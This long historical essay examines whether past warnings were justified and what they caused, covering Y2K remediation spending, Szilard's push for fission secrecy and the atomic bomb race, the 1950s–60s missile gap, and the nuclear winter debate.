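Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Its head estimated, months before the deadline, that 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Anderson found that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. The Conversation reports that Russia also did little. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999, that half of the country's small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the problem.

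Officials expected problems for countries and organisations that were behind in their preparations. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some places. But by midnight in New York, Europe was evidently fine. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare reopened a few days later with few problems.

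Quiggin (2005) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had said in 1999 that the danger was overstated, argues that "fix on failure" would have been enough for most systems. Under that approach, organisations would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they broke, as they did with other software faults.

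Quiggin thinks the evidence for this was available by mid-1999. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical systems had reportedly failed so far, so doubling that number implied no critical failures in 2000 either. That calculation relies heavily on Gartner's guess, and organisations were repairing their critical systems all year. Still, Quiggin's prediction was right, and he made it publicly before the event.

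Anderson also reached his view before the date arrived. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%. Cambridge University then surveyed the systems in its departments and colleges, which included hospital laboratories, particle accelerators and the equivalent of small hotels. None of the faults it found would have seriously disrupted the university, even if staff had ignored them until January 2000. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. Anderson concluded that small business owners who did nothing were probably acting rationally. One weakness of this evidence is that manufacturers had already supplied corrections for the university's most expensive equipment.

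The official reviews give only indirect support for fix on failure. In its final report, the President's Council explained that small businesses had little trouble partly by pointing to earlier surveys, in which over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin reasonably infers that most small firms had fixed their problems on failure. In *Y2K*, written twenty-five years after the event, he says the American report itself concluded that this was the right approach for small firms, which goes further than the passage he quoted in 2005. The Senate committee's final report does not reach that conclusion. It lists malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. If those figures are right, they support Quiggin, because faults were common and did little damage.

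### How the defenders reply

Defenders of the repairs first cite what engineers found in testing. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system locked all the entrances and exits. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. These tests prove that the bug had reached important equipment, but they don't show how much harm it would have done. Engineers can restart a reactor that has shut down safely, but soldiers under attack have no time to repair a missile battery. Quiggin's policy already makes an exception for systems like the missile battery.

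Some testing produced evidence against the warnings. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the projection had fallen to 0.001%. Those chips were the main reason people feared that lifts, power stations and telephone exchanges would all stop at once.

Thomas also argues that the work of others rescued those who started late. Suppliers that corrected their software for American customers could give Italian customers the same correction. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign plants. Better programming tools cut the cost of repairs from $1–2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. Italy's experience therefore doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

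Quiggin replies that shared corrections cannot explain the result if, as officials had claimed, safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy. Not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the corrections and tools. But once those existed, much of the device-by-device checking probably added little.

Some defenders say the laggards had fewer computers and so less to lose. That is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. A better objection is that Italy did more than its reputation suggests. IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Analysts used telephone lines as a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems. The difference in spending over the whole decade was probably larger, since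 the Americans started earlier.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center used a similar index to answer critics who said that countries had spent very different amounts and got the same result. Even adjusted for the number of automated systems, spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center said this was partly because repairs were cheaper for countries that started late, but such a large gap seems to support the critics more, since outcomes were so similar.

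The best evidence against fix on failure is the Down's syndrome screening. Most of the faults in the table were obvious at once, and people worked around them or repaired them within days. But the screening software gave wrong answers that looked normal, and nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure in time, so systems that can fail silently also need checking in advance if people's health depends on them.

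### Was it a false alarm?

People often treat three separate claims about Y2K as one: that the bug was real, that repairing critical systems was worth the cost, and that the predictions of social collapse were justified. We know from the tests and the failures that the bug was real. Quiggin and Thomas also agree that critical systems needed repair. A bank that could no longer calculate its customers' balances, for example, would have been in serious trouble.

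The predictions of collapse have held up badly. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, the chairman of the Senate committee, said that when people asked him whether the world would end, he answered "I don't know", according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Predictions of serious breakdowns in unprepared countries were wrong. De Jager predicted what would happen if nobody repaired anything, and no country ever tested that. But very few embedded chips failed, and people coped easily with the faults that did occur, so collapse was unlikely even without repairs. Some people who approved of the repairs were also angry about the prophecies. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a programmer's column published after the date had passed, estimated that 99% of the money was well spent and scolded those who had predicted a human disaster.

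The money spent on everything else, such as office computers, small firms' accounts and staffroom microwaves, remains in dispute. Quiggin is probably right about those systems, although nobody has done the research that would settle it. He complains that Australia's official account of a programme costing an estimated A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs with benefits. He also complains that almost no serious peer-reviewed research has been done since. The Senate committee judged that the spending was justified, but it relied on what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999. That supports the decision as reasonable at the time but does not show what the money achieved. The committee had also spent two years urging people to prepare, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

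It is also unclear how much useful repair the public warnings caused. The New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year repair project by December 1996, so it must have begun several years before de Jager's article. Other large organisations would have found the fault when their systems began to reject dates after 1999. But Anderson's bank ignored a clear private warning, and few British organisations had done an audit by 1995. Publicity probably made many large organisations start sooner. It may have had more effect on small firms, which had the least to gain.

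### Did the warning do harm?

The clearest harm was waste. One Cambridge department used the bug as a reason to request a new microwave oven. Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K consulting, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock, to make customers replace it. But many organisations also made their first full list of the systems they owned, and some replaced software that was overdue for it.

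Quiggin blames the waste mainly on incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if something broke, perhaps in court. One who repaired everything was safe, because if nothing happened he could say that the repairs had worked, which is the preparedness paradox in reverse. The incentives also discouraged candour. Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project thought the effects would be small but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get changes made. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, partly to get others to act.

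Rushed repairs caused some failures of their own, including the Pentagon's loss of satellite data. An Australian utility that hurriedly replaced its systems could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and needed the state government to rescue it.

Fear did less damage than officials had expected. Some people stockpiled supplies, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, much like the bank in Merton's example. Anderson had worried about a medicine shortage after a British medical practice began giving vulnerable patients 90 days' supply instead of 30. Stocks would have run out if every practice had done the same, but there was no shortage. He also noticed that journalists had covered his early warnings heavily but found his later reassurance boring.

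There is little evidence that Y2K made people distrust experts. The Conversation claims that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite the bug as a reason to ignore expert warnings, and Thomas has heard similar arguments about climate change. Neither offers a survey or other measure of how many people these arguments persuaded. A much-publicised disaster that never arrived plausibly made some people more sceptical of the next warning, but nobody has shown how many, or for how long.

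## Warnings that a rival was ahead in nuclear weapons

Governments wanted nuclear weapons, especially when they thought an enemy might get them first, whereas nobody wanted a thinner ozone layer or computers that misread dates. In 1939 refugee physicists privately warned the American president that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In the late 1950s officials, generals and politicians publicly warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Both rivals turned out to be doing far less than feared, but the United States built the weapons anyway.

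### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after fleeing the Nazis. A neutron strikes an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those strike other nuclei. If each step doubles the number of nuclei that split, about eighty doublings will split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard saw at once that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they found secrecy alien to science.

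In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that German chemists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

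The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. As they finished writing it up, German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had discovered what, but the journals would hold them back. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a competing laboratory in Washington. Niels Bohr went along too, although he doubted the plan would work.

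Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to win funding for nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. A news service had also wrongly implied that the Washington group had announced his main result. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which both began official research.

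Szilard had more success in keeping fission research secret in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use cheap graphite to slow neutrons down. Szilard wanted the figure kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. By that summer a committee of American physicists was vetting papers on fission before publication.

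Withholding a specific technical result, the carbon figure, probably slowed Germany down, but the attempt to hide the general idea failed. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems a stretch, because Germany also lacked the factories and the commitment to build a bomb.

### The Einstein letter and the British report

Szilard turned to warning the government after he failed to keep chain reactions secret. He helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that physicists in Berlin were repeating American work on uranium. The economist Alexander Sachs made the case to Roosevelt in person that October, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt took the purpose to be making sure "the Nazis don't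 blow us up".

Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, and the government provided $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The committee did very little. By early 1941 it had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon.

Two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had more effect from Britain. In early 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, whereas physicists had previously thought in tons (*Crucial?*). Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) credits their paper with starting the British programme. A committee codenamed MAUD followed up the work and reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* adds that the British expected to need only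 about two years.

The findings changed minds in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took them to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but not to start production without permission, and gave a further go-ahead in January 1942, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The chemist James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve the work until after the war, but once he heard that a bomb was practical, he concluded that "we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, 2014).

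American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. His alarm was probably genuine, but it also helped him argue for more work on his own project.

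### A race against nobody

At about the same time, German leaders decided against a major bomb programme. Their physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. A small group continued reactor research. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude that a uranium bomb was technically and economically beyond Germany's reach.

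The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this conclusion while any real doubt remained. In November 1944 a scientific mission following the Allied armies found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, and evidence from laboratories captured in spring 1945 removed the remaining doubt. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once the original reason for the work, the threat of a German bomb, had gone. The others finished the bomb, and the United States used it against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

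The secrecy that kept useful results from Germany also gave the Soviet Union a clue about the Western effort. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He correctly inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

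Flerov's letter was probably not decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* notes that Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American work since 1941. The Wilson Center says that both scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. But Flerov did not need spies to make his inference, because anyone who suddenly stops publishing on a promising subject risks revealing to attentive readers that it matters.

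### Would the bomb have come anyway?

The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that Einstein's letter was vital, and an essay from Not Even Past credits it with starting the steps that led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks little would have changed without it, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others and the committee he set up failed to persuade the officials who mattered. Wellerstein adds that after the war the government inserted copies of the letter into its official account of the project because a famous pacifist's support helped to justify the bomb.

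The timing supports Wellerstein's view. Progress was slow for almost two years after Einstein's letter, but Bush met Roosevelt within three months of seeing the British findings. Wellerstein doubts that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without that push from Britain.

The fear of a German bomb had a much larger effect than the letter, because it drove Frisch and Peierls as well as Szilard. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay written with competition over AI in mind, suggests that scientists moved by this fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. But a decade seems too long, because physicists in several countries understood the chain reaction by 1940 and the United States would soon have had another rival in the Cold War. Without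 the fear of a German bomb, a delay of a few years seems more plausible, and even one year would probably have kept nuclear weapons out of the Second World War. A delay would also have slowed the Soviet bomb, since Soviet spies took so much from the American project.

Even so, the warning was not foolish. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany still had excellent physicists, and until 1942 the two countries' projects were in similar positions. The larger mistake was learning so little about the German project for so long afterwards.

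### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither report, which warned of a coming Soviet lead in missiles. Its main findings leaked to the press within weeks. The fear was that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to strike back.

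The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* predicted 400–500 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, against 200–250 American ones. The secret forecasts were similar. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares the official estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had.

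| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts saw that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and its fuel could not be stored for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

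There were signs at the time that the Soviet missile threat was overstated. In 1959 a panel of experts noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 15 missile tests since the previous November, though it had expected 20 to 30. By early 1960 the CIA had not identified a single ICBM site outside the test range. The Air Force replied that American spies were missing the evidence. Like Groves in 1944, officials found it very hard to prove that something did not exist.

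The Air Force also had a motive to give high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, because a larger threat would help it win a larger budget. Later in 1960 it predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA's director favoured 400 and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, note that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Opposition politicians benefited too. According to Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, John F. Kennedy told voters in the 1960 campaign that "we are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival".

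Just over two weeks after becoming president, Kennedy read in the *New York Times* that his own defence study had found no missile gap. The story came out because his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had been too frank with reporters. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

In September 1961, satellite photographs and information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to 10–25 Soviet launchers. They forecast 75–125 for mid-1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, and the true number fell within that range. The Air Force still put the 1961 number at about 50. The United States had roughly 40 ICBMs by then, so it was ahead of the Soviet Union.

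### Would the build-up have come anyway?

On 30 January 1961, Kennedy ordered faster production of Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch while submerged. On 28 March he announced a further increase, to 29 submarines carrying 464 missiles. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) describes Polaris as the fastest way to fix the missile gap, but the March increase came seven weeks after McNamara had said that there was no gap. The build-up continued after the September estimate, and by 1967 the United States had 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos.

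Much of this would have happened anyway. American engineers first tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, before the Soviet test and Sputnik. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, Eisenhower's planners already expected Minuteman and Polaris to provide most of the country's nuclear deterrent by the mid-1960s. Even without a gap, there was a good argument for such missiles, because those hidden at sea or protected underground are hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

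Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scare brought American ICBMs forward by around five years. That cannot be right for the invention of the missile, given the 1957 test, though it may be closer to the truth for large stockpiles. The scare probably affected how many missiles the country built, and how fast, more than whether it built them. Publicity also made the mistake harder to undo, because a president who had campaigned on a dangerous shortage of missiles could hardly respond to good news by cancelling them.

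Americans had feared a Soviet lead in nuclear weapons, but some were soon tempted to use a US lead to strike first. In July 1961, military and intelligence chiefs briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some of them apparently expected the United States to have enough missile superiority by late 1963 for such an attack to succeed, according to The American Prospect (1994).

The Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force. It had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, about seventeen times as many as in mid-1963, according to a declassified estimate published by The Black Vault. The warnings look partly self-fulfilling, because American superiority surely gave Soviet leaders a reason to build. But it was not their only reason. They had been developing better missiles since about 1958 and probably always wanted several hundred.

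### Why some warnings lead to building and others to restraint

A warning that "they may get there first" is a rival-ahead warning. A warning that "this may destroy us all" is a shared-danger warning. Both can be true of the same weapon, but they give a government opposite advice. In simplified form, a government gains from building a weapon if:

**p × L > C + R**

Here p is the chance that a rival gets the weapon first if the government holds back, and L is the loss if that happens. C is the cost of building the weapon, and R is the danger to the government from building it, through accidents, retaliation or a wider race. Warnings that a rival is ahead raise p, and warnings of a shared danger raise R.

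Suppose L is 100 and C and R add up to 10. If p is 50%, the expected loss from holding back is 50, so the government should build. If better intelligence lowers p to 5%, the expected loss falls to 5, so the government should stop building. Stressing how terrible the weapon is doesn't necessarily encourage restraint, because it raises L as well as R, and listeners who picture the weapon in an enemy's hands will want it more.

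Szilard warned both about a rival getting the atomic bomb and about the dangers of the bomb itself. In 1939, he feared that Hitler would have it first and asked the US government to act. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he circulated a petition, signed by 70 scientists, that asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. The petition did not stop the bombing, but it warned that if rival powers could build such weapons without control, cities in the United States and elsewhere would be in constant danger.

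Restraint is the harder response, because a country can build a weapon alone but needs its rivals' cooperation to avoid a race. Early proposals for international control of nuclear weapons failed because the United States showed little interest and Stalin distrusted them. The superpowers did not agree on limits to their arsenals until 1972. Joliot had a similar concern in 1939, when he turned down Szilard's plan partly because he didn't believe everyone else would stick to it.

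## The warning about nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a period of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. Five American scientists set out the idea in 1983, and one of them, the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, publicized it. Unlike the missile-gap warnings, which had made Americans fear Soviet weapons, this one gave governments a reason to fear using their own. If the scientists were right, a country that launched a surprise nuclear attack could ruin its own harvests even if the enemy never fired back.

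### How smoke could cause a winter

The idea grew out of research on ozone. In 1982 the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* asked the chemist Paul Crutzen how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. As Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter*, a study of the science and politics of the dispute, Crutzen and his colleague John Birks first checked whether the explosions would destroy the ozone layer. They found no large loss, because smaller warheads had replaced the huge bombs of the 1950s. They then considered the fires, and quick calculations suggested that the smoke could block much of the sunlight, though they did not work out how cold it would get.

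Nuclear explosions set cities alight, and hot air carries soot from the fires upward. Sunlight warms the black particles, which heat the air around them, so the smoke rises further. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay for years and spread around the world. It absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space, so the land cools. Crops fail, and countries far from the war lose the grain they import as well as some of their own.

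Scientists understand the middle of this chain better than either end. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies the fires and their smoke as one of the most uncertain parts, along with the response of people and economies to the cold. Past city fires may be a poor guide because modern cities contain different materials. Collapsed buildings may smother a fire or feed it. The cooling also depends heavily on whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, which draws in wind from all sides and lifts far more smoke into the stratosphere. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), firestorms are more likely on flat ground in light wind.

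### The 1983 paper

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated the temperatures for several dozen nuclear war scenarios. Sagan's essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, summarised the results for general readers.

| War | Explosions | Total yield | Result in the Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
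| Baseline: military targets and cities | 10,400 | 5,000 megatons | Daylight falls to a few per cent of normal |
| Cities only | 1,000 | 100 megatons | Daylight falls to a few per cent of normal |
| Military targets only, with no fires at all | 2,250 | 3,000 megatons | Dust alone cools the land by something like 10°C |
| Severe case: military targets and cities | 16,160 | 10,000 megatons | Daylight falls to about 0.1% of normal, too dark for photosynthesis |

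The amount of smoke in these scenarios comes from a simple multiplication:

**smoke = area burned × material burned per unit of area × share that becomes smoke**

In the baseline war, 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn. The fires consume 15,000 tonnes of material per square kilometre and turn 3.6% of it into smoke, about 124 million tonnes in all. City centres add another 13 million. Sagan put the threshold for severe cooling at very roughly 100 million tonnes. If only half that suburban area burned, total smoke would be about 75 million tonnes, below the threshold, and nobody knew the inputs well enough to rule that out.

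The model was also one-dimensional, so it followed smoke up and down but not sideways. Sagan told his readers that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of his later discussion to allow "a small margin of safety", but he also left out effects that might have made the cold last longer.

The most surprising result was that a 100-megaton war, using less than 1% of the world's arsenal, could bring on a nuclear winter. The scenario spread 1,000 small warheads over cities to burn as much as possible. More realistic targeting would have burned relatively few cities and probably caused little cooling. But as Martin points out, people often took the result to mean that any war of that size would bring on a nuclear winter.

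### The campaign

Nearly 100 scientists examined the findings at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. On 30 October Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. A conference in Washington opened the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. The paper did not appear in the journal *Science* until 23 December.

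The historian William Knoblauch (2014) describes a considerable publicity effort. Sagan worked with a public relations firm and prepared presentations for a tour of college campuses. He also joined a televised discussion that followed *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war, and reached tens of millions of Americans in one evening. Martin estimates that the campaign spent many tens of thousands of dollars or more on public relations.

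Critics objected that the public heard the warning before the paper was published. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) argued that most scientists thought such arrangements harmed honest inquiry and resembled stock-market manipulation. The charge is only partly fair, because many scientists had checked the work six months before the public heard of it. But for nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article appeared, outside scientists who doubted it had no published paper to check it against.

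Sagan's essay put the threshold for nuclear winter at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, and he called for cuts of more than 90%. He argued that missile defence would not solve the problem, because even optimists expected 5–30% of attacking warheads to get through. Five per cent of 18,000 is 900, which might be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

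Sagan also saw that governments might draw dangerous conclusions from the warning. A country with few nuclear weapons might build up to the threshold for nuclear winter to be taken seriously. A superpower might move its missiles close to cities, so that any attack on them would set the cities on fire. Or it might develop small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding, making a surprise attack more tempting because it wouldn't harm the climate. Sagan thought governments would probably reject the first two ideas, and none seems to have adopted them because of nuclear winter. Some American strategists did call for weapons that would do less damage to the climate. But Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), note that the Pentagon kept seeking large warheads and planning to attack cities.

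### Nuclear autumn

Other climate scientists soon replaced the one-dimensional model with ones that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work on the subject, concluded in 1986 that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name for the likely effects. Critics treated this as a retreat, and in January 1990 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back".

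Thompson and Schneider rightly rejected the claim that they had refuted the basic idea. By Sagan's figures, a fall of just 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and a fall of 12–15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn. Autumn temperatures in July could therefore still cause famine. International reviews in the 1980s lowered the most extreme forecasts but still predicted a catastrophe, and one concluded that a nuclear war might kill more people outside the warring countries than in them.

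Other claims were weaker from the start. Sagan had based his policy on the sharp threshold, which later researchers rejected or qualified. In a companion paper in *Science*, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 others said that human extinction was possible. Martin found that the paper mentioned this possibility only in its summary and conclusion, and did not explain how everyone would die. He suggests Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep, as a place where people might survive.

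The two sides also disagreed about what they had to prove. Sagan's group wanted to show that the worst case was possible, because leaders ought to know about it. Their critics asked what was most likely, and expected anyone demanding disarmament to be fairly certain. Both questions are reasonable, but Sagan's audience often heard that the worst case was possible and concluded that it was likely.

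The argument became personal. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller objected mainly that the science was too uncertain, and did not directly deny that a war could cool the climate. In 1986 Russell Seitz, a Harvard associate, accused the scientists of presenting conjecture as fact for political ends. Turco replied that Seitz was really a stock investment consultant, which Martin says was inaccurate. The TTAPS scientists defended their peer review and cited studies that agreed with them, but would not concede that politics had influenced their work at all, which was hard to believe because their campaign had a public relations firm.

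### The response in Washington

Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to assess the evidence. The result was Weinberger (1985), *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, the defence secretary's report. As Scouras and colleagues quote it, Weinberger accepted that the climate might suffer and concluded that this only strengthened existing policy, "that nuclear war must be prevented". He rejected the idea that the United States could relax because fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders. He said Soviet scientists were merely repeating American analysis and using it for propaganda. His chapter on policy included sections on modernising American nuclear weapons and on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defence.

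The government had less reason to dismiss the science than critics in the weapons laboratories suggested. In a 1983 study, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where Teller worked, found that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. Those figures are close to Sagan's. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, released the study.

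Rueter and Kalil found that most people in the American debate used nuclear winter to support what they already believed. Hawks saw it as an argument for limited nuclear strikes, newer weapons and missile defence, while doves saw it as one for arms control or complete disarmament. The same thing happened in Australia, where the climate scientist Barrie Pittock cited nuclear winter as a reason to leave the nuclear alliance with the United States. The government replied that Australia would gain nothing by closing American bases, because the smoke would reach it anyway.

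The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest account of the episode, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy. That seems right for the United States. Reagan had already said in April 1982, more than a year before the *Parade* article, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the warning did not change his plans for missile defence. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) argues that the theory did influence the American debate about nuclear weapons. That may well be right, but influencing a debate is easier than changing government policy.

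### What Gorbachev said

Rubinson's stronger evidence comes from the Soviet Union. The dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his Moscow Trust Group held demonstrations to publicise nuclear winter, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". Soviet leaders welcomed the theory as an argument against American weapons but were alarmed when their own citizens used it against Soviet ones. Because they would not tell the public about the danger, nuclear winter also became an argument for free speech. Knoblauch accepts that this protest challenged Soviet policy. He cites the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for an international physicians' movement against nuclear war as a sign of success, but that prize went to a different group, so it is poor evidence that Brodsky influenced Soviet leaders.

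Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that models made by Russian and American scientists had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus" to act.

The warning could plausibly have reached Gorbachev through the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. In 1983 Sagan thanked Velikhov, among others, for organising independent Soviet checks of the findings, and Velikhov later became one of Gorbachev's main technical advisers on arms control. Martin, writing while Gorbachev was still in power, thought that Soviet scientists close to him had used nuclear winter to influence disarmament proposals.

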